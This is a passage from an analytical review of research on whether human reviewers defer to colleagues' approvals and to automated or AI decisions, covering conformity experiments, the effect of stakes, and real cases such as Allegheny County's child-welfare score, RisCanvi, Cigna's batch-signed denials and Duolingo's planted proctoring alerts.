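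A norm might influence reviewers through regret, because people may feel worse about a bad decision when they have gone against what everyone else does. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, gave 245 people in the United Kingdom a story in which they were new employees at a consulting firm. They could ask either an AI tool or a senior analyst for help with a report, and had seen which one their colleagues or their superior usually asked. Participants read which one they had chosen and that the client disliked the report, then rated their regret from 1 to 5.

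On average, going against the norm raised regret by 0.25 points, and using the AI raised it by 0.89. But the norm affected regret almost only among people who had used the AI. Their regret averaged about 4.3 when others usually asked the analyst and 3.9 when others usually asked the AI. Regret among people who had asked the analyst averaged about 3.2 either way.

This fits poorly with the idea that an AI-friendly workplace makes people afraid to go without the AI. In this story, following the norm of using the AI gave people some comfort, but turning to a human instead did them hardly any harm. One possible reason is that a human adviser can take some of the blame. In their written explanations, some participants who had ignored an AI norm blamed the analyst, and Kornowicz and colleagues found that participants blamed technology less than people.

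Regret was 0.16 points higher when the norm came from the superior than when it came from colleagues, but the difference was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the norms had no influence, since every version of the story contained one. Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that the superior's higher status may not have come across clearly enough. Participants also imagined a choice that the researchers had made for them, so the study is better evidence of how a bad outcome feels than of which option people would pick.

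### Being seen to rely on AI

An audience could lead a reviewer to follow an AI more or less, depending on what she thinks it wants to see. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026), an audience made people follow the AI less. Almog hired 450 freelancers in the United States through the online marketplace Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven". After answering each one, workers saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, while their own first answers were right about 55% of the time.

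A human resources specialist would score the workers, and 30% would be offered a second job at twice the pay, with better scores improving their chances. The specialist would see only how many final answers were correct for one group, but would also see how often workers had switched to the AI's answer for the others. All workers knew that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be on the same task with the same AI.

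Workers switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of images when their switching was private and on 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Final accuracy was 79.1% in the private group and 76.4% in the visible group. Visibility made workers reject the AI's recommendations more often, but they were no better at choosing which ones to reject. Almog simulated the private group randomly rejecting 14% of the recommendations they had accepted, and their gain from the AI fell to almost exactly that of the visible group.

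The workers apparently feared looking unsure of themselves. When they could choose a quality for their public feedback to highlight, 25.8% of those who expected it to mention their use of AI chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 11.9% of the private group. The fear had some basis, because when returning workers scored one another's records, they penalised three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer, even though they would earn more by picking an accurate partner.

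That penalty is large enough to change what a worker should do. If only accuracy counted, she should switch to an AI that is right 85% of the time whenever she is less than 85% sure of her own answer. If each switch also lowers her score by a third as much as a wrong answer does, she should switch only when she is less than about 52% sure (0.85 − 0.33). Between those two levels, she protects her score by keeping her own answer even though the AI's is more likely to be right, which is the reverse of blame-shifting.

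The effect doesn't seem to require money. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, gave 220 people a similar task and paid a bonus purely for accuracy. Everyone had a short video call with the researcher at the end to learn whether they had earned the bonus. Half expected the researcher to go over how often they had switched to the AI's answer compared with other people. This half switched on 39.5% of images, and the rest switched on 44%. Their accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.2%, and they were more likely to say they felt uncomfortable about the call.

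Both experiments are fairly clean evidence of normative influence, because the audience gave people no information about which answers were right. They also show that normative pressure needn't favour the machine. A reviewer whose manager tracks overrides and treats them as a nuisance might respond the opposite way, but neither experiment included such an audience.

### What people say aloud and what they write down

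Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, used a version of Asch's procedure to compare an AI with a human majority more directly. Their 165 participants considered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In 12 of them, the answer participants heard from others contradicted the one most people in their culture would give.

One group heard answers from six people on a video call, all working for the researchers. Two other groups heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an autonomous AI, though a hidden assistant controlled it. The voice gave one group only its choice and gave the other its choice with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. A control group answered without outside influence. Participants in the other three groups said their own answer aloud and then entered an answer on an individual form.

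The AI that gave reasons and the human majority both influenced participants more than the AI that gave only its choice. The experiment found no significant difference between the first two, but with about 40 people in each group, this doesn't show that their influence was equal. The measure of conformity is also confusing, because Venerina and colleagues treat answers close to a set of predictions as a sign of conformity, but say that the predictions came from the control group, which had nobody to conform to.

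The difference between spoken and written answers is easier to interpret. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from what the same person wrote on the form. With the AI, the figure was 2.6% when it gave reasons and 0.8% when it didn't. People who agreed with the group aloud often didn't agree on paper, which is what we would expect from normative influence. One participant described a "fear of judgement" and of "some kind of social punishment".

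Participants who heard the AI's reasons mostly wrote the same answer they had said aloud, so the AI may have changed their minds. But the six people on the call gave no reasons, and might have persuaded more participants if they had. An AI may also exert some social pressure. Venerina and colleagues cite Liel and Zalmanson's finding that people conform to an AI partly because disagreeing with it makes them uncomfortable.

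Moral dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so these participants weren't letting errors stand, as someone does who leaves a grading mistake uncorrected. The difference between their spoken and written answers is still relevant to human review. Someone who enters a decision on her own screen is more like the participant filling in the form, so colleagues' approval may sway her less than the spoken answers suggest, unless they will see what she enters.

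### What three approvals are worth

Following other people is often sensible, but how sensible depends on how well they check. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, quantifies this dependence.

Suppose that an automated system is wrong in 10% of cases and three people have each approved one of its outputs. Each of them passes 98% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones, and each decides independently. For every 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong, and 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 of these get all three approvals. Of the 900 right outputs, 900 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 847 do. The chance that an output with three approvals is wrong is therefore

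0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 847) ≈ 0.1%

A fourth reviewer who trusts these colleagues is hardly being careless. If the three people instead pass 80% of wrong outputs, 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2 of the wrong outputs get through, and the chance of error is

51.2 ÷ (51.2 + 847) ≈ 5.7%

If three reviewers check an output in turn and each passes 80% of the wrong ones they see, together they catch less than half of the wrong outputs. That rate is plausible, since participants in Shaw and Nave's study adopted a chatbot's wrong answers about 80% of the time when they asked it for help.

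Under the checking rule, if a check costs the fourth reviewer $0.50, a 0.1% chance of error makes checking worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than about $530. If the chance is 5.7%, the threshold falls to about $9. A reviewer who wrongly assumes that her colleagues were careful will therefore let through a $500 mistake that she should have checked for, even if she cares a great deal about the result.

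To count as independent in this calculation, reviewers must miss different errors as well as not talk to one another. Suppose each colleague still passes 20% of wrong outputs, but they all pass the same ones because none of them can see those errors. All three then approve 20 wrong outputs in every 1,000. An output with three approvals has a 2.3% chance of being wrong, more than 20 times the figure for independent reviewers, although each person's record is the same in both cases.

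### When approvals copy one another

In 1992, the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described the *information cascade*, in which people deciding one after another sensibly ignore their own information and follow the people before them. A cascade can happen only if people see what others decided but not the evidence behind it.

In a simple version, an output is as likely to be wrong as right, and each reviewer forms an impression of the case that is correct 70% of the time. The first reviewer thinks the output is right and approves it. If the second reviewer agrees, she approves it too. If she thinks it is wrong, her impression and the first reviewer's cancel out, and she tosses a coin.

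If she approves, the third reviewer sees two approvals. Even if the output looks wrong to him, the chance that it is wrong is only about 43%, so he should approve it whatever he thinks. The fourth reviewer therefore learns nothing from his approval and is in the same position as the third, as is every later reviewer.

The later approvals in this sequence add no evidence that the output is right, even though no reviewer is lazy or timid. The chance that the output is wrong is about 25% after two approvals and still about 25% after ten. If ten people had each recorded a favourable impression without seeing the others' decisions, it would be about 0.02%. In this example, the first two reviewers both approve about one wrong output in five, so everyone after them approves it too.

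A good automated system can start a cascade by itself. If reviewers know that the system is right 90% of the time and that their own impressions are right 70% of the time, even the first reviewer has reason to approve an output that looks wrong to her, because the chance that it is wrong is only about 21%. Every reviewer after her can reason the same way. The chance that the output is right is then still 90% after ten approvals, but someone who took them for ten separate checks would think it almost certainly right.

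Cascades can also break easily, because they rest on little evidence. If others know that the fifth reviewer has a much more reliable way of checking, her rejection should outweigh all four approvals before it. In Asch's experiments, by contrast, a dissenter who offered no better evidence about the lines still made people less likely to follow the majority.

People seem to discount copied opinions to some extent. In the headline experiments, the AI influenced participants partly through earlier participants, who had also seen its verdicts. Lu and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that people gave their peers' opinions slightly less weight when most of those peers agreed with the AI. Participants could see the AI's verdict beside their peers' opinions, so they might have guessed where the agreement came from. A reviewer who sees only a list of names marked "approved" can't compare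 those approvals with the AI's verdict in this way.

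## Whether higher stakes strengthen or weaken conformity

The second half of the common-sense claim is that a reviewer who cares about the result will rely more on her colleagues' approval, because she doubts her own judgment or is afraid to disagree. No published experiment appears to have varied both the stakes and other people's approval of the same wrong automated decision. The closest experiments show people either a wrong majority judgment, with no machine involved, or a wrong automated decision that nobody else has approved.

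To test whether stakes affect conformity, a study has to compare high-stakes decisions with low-stakes ones. Venerina and colleagues found that people went along with a group when asked about sacrificing lives, but every question was a moral dilemma. Participants might have gone along just as often when choosing a restaurant.

### Two wrong witnesses

The students in Asch's experiments lost nothing by misjudging the length of a line. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, gave participants a reason to care about their answers and varied how hard the task was. Participants saw a photograph of one person, then a line-up of four, and called out the number of the person they had just seen, who might now be wearing different clothes. Two people working for the researchers answered first, and on 26 trials they both gave the same wrong number.

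In the experiment described in Open Textbooks' *The Importance of the Task* (2016), the researchers raised the stakes for some participants by telling them that the task was an important measure of eyewitness ability and that the most accurate would receive $20. They told the others that it was part of a pilot study and that their decisions weren't very important. In the easy version, participants saw the first photograph for five seconds and the line-up for ten. In the hard version, they saw the photograph for half a second and the line-up for one second.

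When the task was important, participants followed the wrong answer less often in the easy version and more often in the hard version. A second study also found an increase on a hard task, but the evidence for a decrease on an easy task comes only from the first study.

The researchers counted every trial on which a participant gave the pair's wrong answer. That count must include some trials on which she would have picked the same face anyway. This matters little for the hard version, where the count went up, because people who try harder should make fewer mistakes of their own. The decrease in the easy version is more ambiguous, because participants may have become more willing to contradict the pair or may have looked at the photographs more carefully.

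The experiment raised the stakes by both offering a small prize and telling participants that the task was important. According to Wright, Memon and colleagues in *When Eyewitnesses Talk*, participants in the important version also believed the police and courts would use the results. The experiment can't show which of these mattered.

Wright and colleagues attribute the two results to different kinds of influence. In the easy version, most participants would have known the right face, so those who gave the wrong number did so to avoid disagreeing (normative influence). They were weighing the downside of disagreeing against the downside of being wrong, and importance made being wrong worse. In the hard version, participants had only a faint memory and used the pair's answer as evidence (informational influence).

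This is plausible, but participants gave their answers aloud, so the results don't show what they would have said in private. Other memory research partly supports the explanation. Wright and colleagues cite several studies in which people kept reporting someone else's mistakes when tested alone, and one that compared private and public answers and found a lot of conformity in both.

They also describe a criminal case with real stakes. Three employees were present when Timothy McVeigh rented the truck used in the Oklahoma City bombing. Two of them initially thought he had been alone, but came to believe he had an accomplice after talking to the third, who was more confident. The FBI now thinks the "accomplice" was an innocent customer who rented a different truck the next day. The case shows that people can adopt a colleague's error when a great deal depends on their answer, but it doesn't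 show that the high stakes made them more likely to do so.

### Why importance would make anyone follow

The result for easy tasks can be explained by weighing the cost of a mistake against the discomfort of disagreeing. Suppose a participant is 95% sure of her own answer and gives the pair's answer a 5% chance of being right. Contradicting them improves her chance of being correct by 90 percentage points, but causes discomfort that she would pay $2 to avoid. She should speak up if 0.9 × L > $2, where L is what a mistake costs her. She therefore goes along if a mistake costs $1, but contradicts them if it costs $20.

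The same reasoning doesn't explain the result for hard tasks. If she thinks the pair's answer is 60% likely to be right and her own 40%, following them gives her a better chance of being right and also spares her the discomfort, so she should follow them as readily on a trivial matter as on an important one.

If a person follows the others more often when her answer is important, something must hold her back when little is at stake. She may enjoy backing her own impression, or answer with the first face that comes to mind without considering what the others might have seen. Importance may also make her doubt a memory she would otherwise have trusted, which is close to Wright and colleagues' explanation. Or she may be afraid of making an important mistake alone.

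A human reviewer who treats her colleagues' approval as evidence should care how carefully they checked, but one who is afraid of being wrong alone may be reassured by approval from colleagues who never looked at the decision.

People sometimes consider who agrees with them, as well as how many do. Wright and colleagues describe an experiment in which students watched a video of a phone being stolen and picked the thief from a line-up that didn't include him, so every choice was wrong. The students then learned that either 97% or 4% of an earlier group had made the same choice. If the earlier group were police officers, agreement made the students rate their own memories more highly, so they became more confident in a mistake. If the group were schoolchildren, whose memories the students thought poor, agreement made no difference.

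### Easy images and a wrong AI

Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, come closest to testing how stakes affect conformity to a machine. Across four studies, they gave 1,445 online workers simple image-classification tasks along with AI recommendations, some of them wrong. People could do these tasks perfectly without help, but a substantial share followed the wrong recommendations.

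*Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023), an earlier conference version, covers three studies with 1,085 participants and reports conformity on 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. The tasks were so easy that people would have made few of these errors alone. The figures are therefore better evidence of the machine's influence than the much higher rate for chatbot answers in Shaw and Nave's experiment, where people often reached the same wrong answer by themselves.

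Participants followed the AI less when they thought their decisions would have a high real-life impact. This agrees with what Baron and colleagues found for easy line-ups, and both results go against the claim that people defer more when more is at stake.

Discomfort at disagreeing with the AI accounted for part of the conformity. Liel and Zalmanson interpret this discomfort as normative pressure from the legitimacy people give algorithms at work or in society. When the company paying her provides an AI's recommendation, a worker may feel she is supposed to use it, even when she can see that the image shows something else.

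If that is right, these workers seem to have deferred to the machine when little was at stake because getting the label right wasn't worth the discomfort. Their indifference to the result made them more likely to defer. The common-sense claim that low-stakes errors come from indifference and high-stakes errors from deference would then have the effect of stakes backwards for plain errors.

The evidence that discomfort causes conformity is weaker than the evidence for conformity itself, because researchers can randomly assign people a wrong recommendation but can't assign discomfort. Someone who follows wrong recommendations because she isn't paying attention might still say that disagreeing feels uncomfortable. Discomfort also explains only part of the effect, so inattention and a belief that the AI knew better may also contribute.

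Perceived impact has a similar problem. It belongs with cases where importance is only described, because it concerns what workers believed about their labels. A worker who thinks a label matters may both look at the image longer and become more willing to contradict the AI. Either change would reduce conformity, but only the second involves resisting pressure.

This research compares advice from an AI with advice from other people. *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2020) reports initial results suggesting that wrong advice was highly persuasive when it seemed to come from an AI, even compared with advice presented as coming from a crowd. The 2023 version also reports that workers were more likely to follow recommendations from an algorithm than identical ones from humans. Like the comparison by Bogert et al., this doesn't show how much colleagues' approval would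 add to the influence of a wrong AI label.

### When following the majority costs money

*Stakes and expertise modulate conformity in economic choice* (Greenberg and Liljeholm, 2021) uses "stakes" in a narrower sense. The experiment varied whether following the majority cost participants anything, but kept the size of the prize the same.

The 37 participants, all students at the University of California, Irvine, first learned how often each of six slots on a game board paid out 10 cents. Each slot paid 20%, 50% or 80% of the time. Participants had to practise until they could estimate every slot's chances to within 20 percentage points. They then made 60 choices between two slots after seeing what 16 earlier players had supposedly chosen. Labels identified each player as a high or low earner. The researchers had invented these players, and the money was imaginary.

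Participants followed the majority much less often when doing so cost them money. Following the majority cost nothing when the two slots paid equally often, but it cost 3 or 6 cents on average when the majority had picked the worse slot (a difference of 30 or 60 percentage points in the chance of winning 10 cents). Participants almost never followed a majority of low earners when it had picked the worse slot.

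A majority of high earners was harder to resist, particularly for participants who didn't know the slots well. Participants who estimated the slots' chances less accurately at the end had followed the high earners to the worse slot more often. The correlation between accuracy and following the high earners was −0.56 when the dissenting minority were also mostly high earners and −0.44 when they weren't. Accuracy didn't reliably predict whether participants followed low earners.

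The experiment is mainly about knowledge, because participants could avoid a costly majority only if they knew it was costly. Greenberg and Liljeholm also make this point, noting that someone who knows the majority is wrong does not need its choices as evidence. They suggest that when nothing depends on the choice, people may follow the majority simply because they like belonging to it.

Comparing the 3-cent losses with the 6-cent ones would have tested stakes more directly, but the analysis combined them. That comparison would still have been imperfect, because a slot that pays out 60 percentage points less often is also easier to recognise as the worse one. Only 37 people took part, 32 of them women, so the exact correlations could easily differ in another group.

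Greenberg and Liljeholm's main finding needs more caution. They conclude that the minority's expertise affected how often people followed a low-earning majority, but only when following it cost nothing. Yet their detailed results also show a significant effect when following it did cost something, and the contrast they rely on for the cost-free choices wasn't significant (p = 0.18).

### Pandas and money

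Two experiments run by the University of California San Diego seem to support the claim more clearly. The university's press article, *To Risk It All or Not?*, reports that other people's choices influenced participants more when pandas' lives were at stake than when money was. *People conform to social norms when gambling with lives or money* (Jiang, Marcowski and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the article, gives a more mixed result.

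In the panda experiment, 360 students imagined a disease outbreak at a wildlife refuge. They chose repeatedly between a programme that would certainly save 10 pandas and one with a 50% chance of saving a larger number, which varied between choices. Other students made the same choices about pandas lost instead of pandas saved. After a first round, participants guessed what most people had chosen and were told whether they were right. The researchers adjusted this feedback to make the group seem either cautious or fond of risk. Participants then made their own choices again.

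A separate experiment with 283 students used the same procedure with imaginary money that they could win or lose. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of risky choices after participants learned about the group.

| Type of choice | What the group seemed to prefer | Change with pandas | Change with money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saving pandas or winning money | The safe option | −10 | −3 |
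| Saving pandas or winning money | The gamble | +16 | +26 |
| Losing pandas or money | The safe option | −27 | −27 |
| Losing pandas or money | The gamble | +7 | +5 |

Participants moved towards the group in every row. The difference between pandas and money was statistically significant only in the top two rows, where it went in opposite directions. Averaged over the four rows, participants moved about 15 points in both experiments. The press article's general claim that pandas increased conformity therefore fits only one of the four comparisons.

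Jiang suggests that people followed the group in choices about pandas to avoid blame, since losing endangered animals has worse social consequences than losing money. That explanation would fit better if the effect had appeared when pandas were dying, but in those choices participants followed the group about as much as they did over money. Pandas increased conformity only when the group was cautious and the choice was about saving animals, so perhaps people found caution more appropriate there.

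These choices had no right answer and nobody was reviewing anything, but the results do show that uncertainty matters. In most conditions, participants moved furthest on the choices where they had originally been split about evenly between the two options. The influence mostly lasted when they chose again three days later, which suggests that the group had changed their preferences, not just embarrassed them into agreeing. Participants didn't seem to notice much of this. They rated the influence of other people's choices at an average of 32 out of 100 for pandas and 35 for money.

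### Plain errors and uncertain ones

Task difficulty may explain why these results differ. Higher stakes reduce conformity when a person can see the error, because they give her a reason to put up with the discomfort of saying so. They increase conformity when she can't tell what is right, because they make her look for help, and other people's answers are what she has to go on.

The part about plain errors is better supported. Baron and colleagues found it with people who had briefly seen a face and heard two witnesses give wrong answers, and Liel and Zalmanson found it almost three decades later with online workers and an AI. The studies used different kinds of stakes and different sources of pressure, so a flaw in just one of them is unlikely to explain both results.

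The claim about uncertain answers rests mainly on the hard line-ups. Jiang and colleagues found that people followed others most when they were torn, but higher stakes didn't consistently strengthen this effect. Some students may not have cared more about pandas than money, which would weaken the comparison. Greenberg and Liljeholm found that poor knowledge made people more likely to follow a wrong expert majority, but their study didn't vary the stakes.

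Experiments with machine advice fit the second part poorly. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, money made people rely on the AI less, although most didn't know the answers. The accuracy bonus that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues offered barely changed how often people adopted a program's predictions. The payments were small, and participants in the film experiments could decline to answer, unlike a witness who had to call out a number. But if uncertainty and higher stakes always pushed people towards whatever advice was available, these experiments should have shown some sign of it.

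People may treat a colleague differently from a program. Two witnesses who saw the same line-up each have information of their own, and a colleague can share the blame for a mistake, which a program can't. A reviewer who is unsure and has much to lose might then trust the AI no more than before, but trust two colleagues who agree with it much more. The claim would then still hold for uncertain cases. This is a guess, because nobody has studied stakes, an AI's advice and colleagues' agreement together.

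Whether an error is plain also depends on what the reviewer has checked. The Greek teacher who sees a 5 beside a page of answers may be unsure whether it is fair, but once she has counted four correct answers, she knows it isn't. If high stakes make her count, the error becomes plain to her, and the stakes then help her override the mark. Her colleagues' approval can prevent this by persuading her that she doesn't need to count.

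### Approval in place of a check

The checking rule shows when approval would have that effect. In the earlier examples, a reviewer whose check cost $0.50 checked only if an error would cost more than $5. Once three colleagues she thought diligent had approved the decision, she checked only if an error would cost more than about $530.

| Cost of an error | Nobody has approved | Three trusted colleagues have approved |
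| --- | --- | --- |
| Below $5 | She doesn't check | She doesn't check |
| Between $5 and $530 | She checks | She doesn't check |
| Above $530 | She checks | She checks |

Her colleagues' approval affects whether she checks only in the middle row, where the stakes are between $5 and $530. Below $5, she wouldn't check whatever her colleagues thought. Above $530, she checks regardless, because ruling out even a small chance of error is worth fifty cents.

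Researchers who compared errors costing $1 with errors costing $100 would find that approval mattered more at high stakes, as the common-sense claim predicts. If they compared $100 with $1,000 instead, they would find that it mattered less. The same pattern of behaviour could therefore lead to contradictory conclusions, depending on the sums chosen. A good experiment would need at least three levels of stakes, with one high enough to make checking worthwhile despite the approvals.

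The reviewer in this example is willing to disagree and confident that she could find the error if she looked. Her colleagues' approval affects her at $100 because it makes an error seem unlikely. So if a study found that approval matters more at high stakes, that wouldn't show that people had deferred out of timidity or self-doubt. Researchers would also need to know whether the reviewers had opened the evidence.

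If she makes a mistake, it is in judging how careful her colleagues are. Suppose they were as careless as the second set of colleagues in the earlier calculation, whose approvals left a 5.7% chance of error. The check she skips when $100 is at stake would then have cost her $0.50 and saved an average of $5.70.

The whole range rises when she feels less responsible. If she feels answerable for only 4% of the loss, as in the earlier example, the range is $125 to about $13,000. Approval may also reduce the share she feels answerable for. Suppose she took full responsibility when reviewing alone but now splits it equally with the three colleagues. Her threshold after their approval is then about $2,100 instead of $530. Their approval has made an error seem less likely and made her feel less responsible for it, and someone who saw only that she hadn't checked the decision couldn't tell how much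 each effect had contributed.

The example shows only that a sensible person could behave as the common-sense claim describes without having the motives assumed in that claim. It does not prove that people reason as she does in the example. The probabilities and losses are invented, and changing them would move both thresholds.

The rule also covers a case that experiments on conformity and stakes have mostly missed, where the reviewer can find the error, but only with some work. In the hard line-ups, the photographs were gone, so participants couldn't check anything however much they cared. In the image tasks, checking took only a glance, so the rule predicts that almost everyone checked. The workers who still followed the AI must have been inattentive, or have seen the right answer and given the wrong one, which the rule doesn't cover.

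## Wrong decisions in deployed systems and chains of reviewers

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely tell how many wrong automated decisions people let stand, because nobody knows which decisions were wrong. To find out, they need either a fault that leaves a record or an organisation that lets them plant errors among its real cases. Most figures from working systems show only how often people agree with the machine, which is much harder to interpret.

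### A fault in a child-welfare score

The strongest evidence in reviewers' favour comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. If a child's predicted risk of being removed from home scores 18 or more, the tool marks the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

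Some time after the launch, it emerged that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so some of the displayed scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*) recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions on 11,802 calls where the workers had a free choice.

Workers investigated 66% of all calls marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. They dismissed 43% of the mistaken ones, although each dismissal needed a supervisor's agreement. They also investigated almost 60% of the calls whose displayed scores of 11 to 15 were too low, compared with around 30% of the other calls displayed in that range. Social workers' visits suggest that these were good choices. More than half of the investigated calls with understated scores led to services for the family, compared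 with 15% of the others in that range.

The 57% is not quite the rate at which workers accepted wrong decisions, because the score leaves out what the caller said, and a call wrongly marked as mandatory could still deserve a visit. Workers investigated about 45% of all calls, and since most scoring errors were small, many of the wrongly marked calls probably belonged just below the threshold. The fault may therefore have caused far fewer unnecessary visits than the 57% implies.

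Before the launch, workers investigated 58% of the calls that would have deserved the mandatory label, compared with 71% afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool, but workers investigated these calls about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score caused the rise, calls with low displayed scores shouldn't have shared in it. Perhaps the fault mostly hid long family histories, which workers could see for themselves in the county's records. That would make these errors unusually easy to find.

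De-Arteaga and colleagues also credit the workers' access to the original records, and note that these workers had learned to make the decision before the tool existed. Staff who have only ever worked with a score might do worse. The workers showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Caution may explain why they were better at correcting scores that were too low, since a needless visit to a family is a less frightening mistake than leaving a child in danger.

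Research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found that when officials in Maryland miscalculated recommended sentences, judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but were more likely to go along with ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

### What an agreement rate leaves open

In Catalonia, prison staff almost always agree with RisCanvi, a system that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending and informs parole decisions. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* explains that staff make the final decision and can reject the system's result. But they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to a report by Saura and Aragó cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). An outside audit, Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, found that staff changed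 the result in fewer than 5% of cases.

As in the DocBot example, the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether people agreed in the right cases. In 1,000 ratings, 96.8% agreement means staff changed 32. If the algorithm got exactly those 32 wrong, staff caught every error. If it got 200 wrong, they accepted at least 168 of the errors, a wrong-acceptance rate of at least 84%.

Alongside the agreement rate, Agudo and colleagues report that only 18% of prisoners rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. "High risk" need not mean "more likely than not", so this figure does not show that staff approved wrong ratings 82% of the time. If, say, 3% of the prisoners rated as low-risk reoffend, the high-risk group is six times as likely to reoffend, and a member of staff who accepts the rating has made no mistake about the 82% who do not. She may still treat them too harshly if she thinks the label means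 that they will probably reoffend, and Agudo and colleagues think officials are unlikely to know the 18% figure.

There are better reasons to suspect that staff sometimes defer to RisCanvi. They see one button to validate its assessment and another to modify it, and are never asked for their own judgment. When Agudo and colleagues simulated this arrangement with members of the public, wrong AI assessments harmed participants' judgments more if participants saw the assessments before making up their minds. ICREA (2024), a Catalan research institution, describes the tool as about as accurate as human experts but more lenient than prison officials. If officials would be stricter when working alone, we would expect them to disagree with the tool more than 3.2% of the time.

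Frequent disagreement with an algorithm can also make decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. A court that encouraged all its judges to override more often would probably get worse decisions from most of them.

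These judges and the hotline workers faced different kinds of error. The Allegheny tool had miscounted facts that workers could look up. A bail algorithm can have every fact right and still mispredict what a defendant will do, because nobody can know that for certain. A judge can improve on its prediction only if she has relevant information that the algorithm lacks. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the successful judges used more of this private information and reacted less strongly to conspicuous events.

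### Denials signed in batches

Some reviewers approve automated decisions without seeing any evidence. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and treatments. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

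One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. At the average speed, that would take about 40 hours. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said the system existed to speed up payments, and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them.

None of this shows how many of the denials were wrong. A congressional letter to Cigna mentioned a type of denial that is overturned about 80% of the time, but ProPublica says this figure covers requests for approval before treatment. The 300,000 denials came after treatment and went through a different system. Cigna set a handling time of four minutes for advance approval requests, according to a later ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, an American doctors' organisation. Medical directors complained that even four minutes wasn't enough to do the job well.

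These figures cover only Cigna. The executive who led the work on its system said that his team had built a similar one at UnitedHealthcare, but ProPublica gives no comparable figures for that company. UnitedHealthcare said only that it used technology to make fast decisions in line with the law.

The checking rule fits the company's incentives well. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal against these denials. If one denial in ten is wrong, and the company ends up paying for a wrongly refused $350 test only when the patient appeals, then letting a denial through unchecked costs the company an average of 0.05 × 0.1 × $350 = $1.75. That pays for very little of a doctor's time to read the file, while a wrongly refused patient faces the whole $350 bill.

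The hotline workers had a better chance to check than the Cigna doctors did, so comparing them doesn't show that people check when a child's safety is at stake but not when a blood test is. The hotline workers had the family's records and time to read them. Former Cigna employees said that the doctors saw no patient records, and Cigna sent the doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. The definition of automation bias proposed by Jovchevski and colleagues excludes people with no reasonable chance to check, so it doesn't cover the doctors' signatures.

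### False alerts among real exams

The Duolingo English Test is an online exam that people take at home, often to support a university or visa application. Software flags possible cheating, and human proctors review its alerts alongside a video of the exam. In *When Machines Mislead* (2025), Duolingo's researchers tested the proctors by attaching fake alerts to old recordings in which nobody had cheated. Each alert marked a moment when the test taker had supposedly been copying a text. The proctors reviewed these recordings as part of their normal work, and their answers didn't affect anybody's result.

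The proctors upheld half of the fake alerts. Lee (2026), a Duolingo engineer, adds in the talk *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* that the same proctors consistently scored above 90% on the company's accuracy checks. They were skilled, were doing their usual job, and believed a real person's exam result was at stake. Low stakes and lack of training are therefore poor explanations for their mistakes.

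The errors were harder to see than a miscounted mark because a proctor had to judge from video whether someone was composing a sentence or copying one. The alert also showed her where to look for something suspicious. Without an alert, the proctors would presumably have accused far fewer than half of these people, but the experiment did not test this.

Duolingo then changed the instructions to describe an alert as preliminary and require proctors to find independent evidence in the video before upholding it. Proctors rejected 71% of fake alerts under the new instructions, up from 50%, but also 13% of genuine alerts, up from 9%. Duolingo ran the two versions one after the other and didn't assign proctors to them at random, so something else may have contributed to these increases.

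The new instructions would reduce total errors if more than 16% of real alerts are false, and increase them if fewer are. At 16%, proctors would clear about 3.4 more honest test takers per 100 alerts (16 × 0.21) and let through about 3.4 more cheats (84 × 0.04). Even below that rate, Duolingo might prefer the new instructions, since accusing an honest person is arguably much worse than missing a cheat. Real false alerts may also be harder to reject than the fake ones, because the fake ones were added to recordings in which the software had originally found nothing suspicious.

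### Approving what an AI agent does

Software developers now review automated decisions dozens of times a day. Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, can run commands on a user's computer and has usually asked for permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

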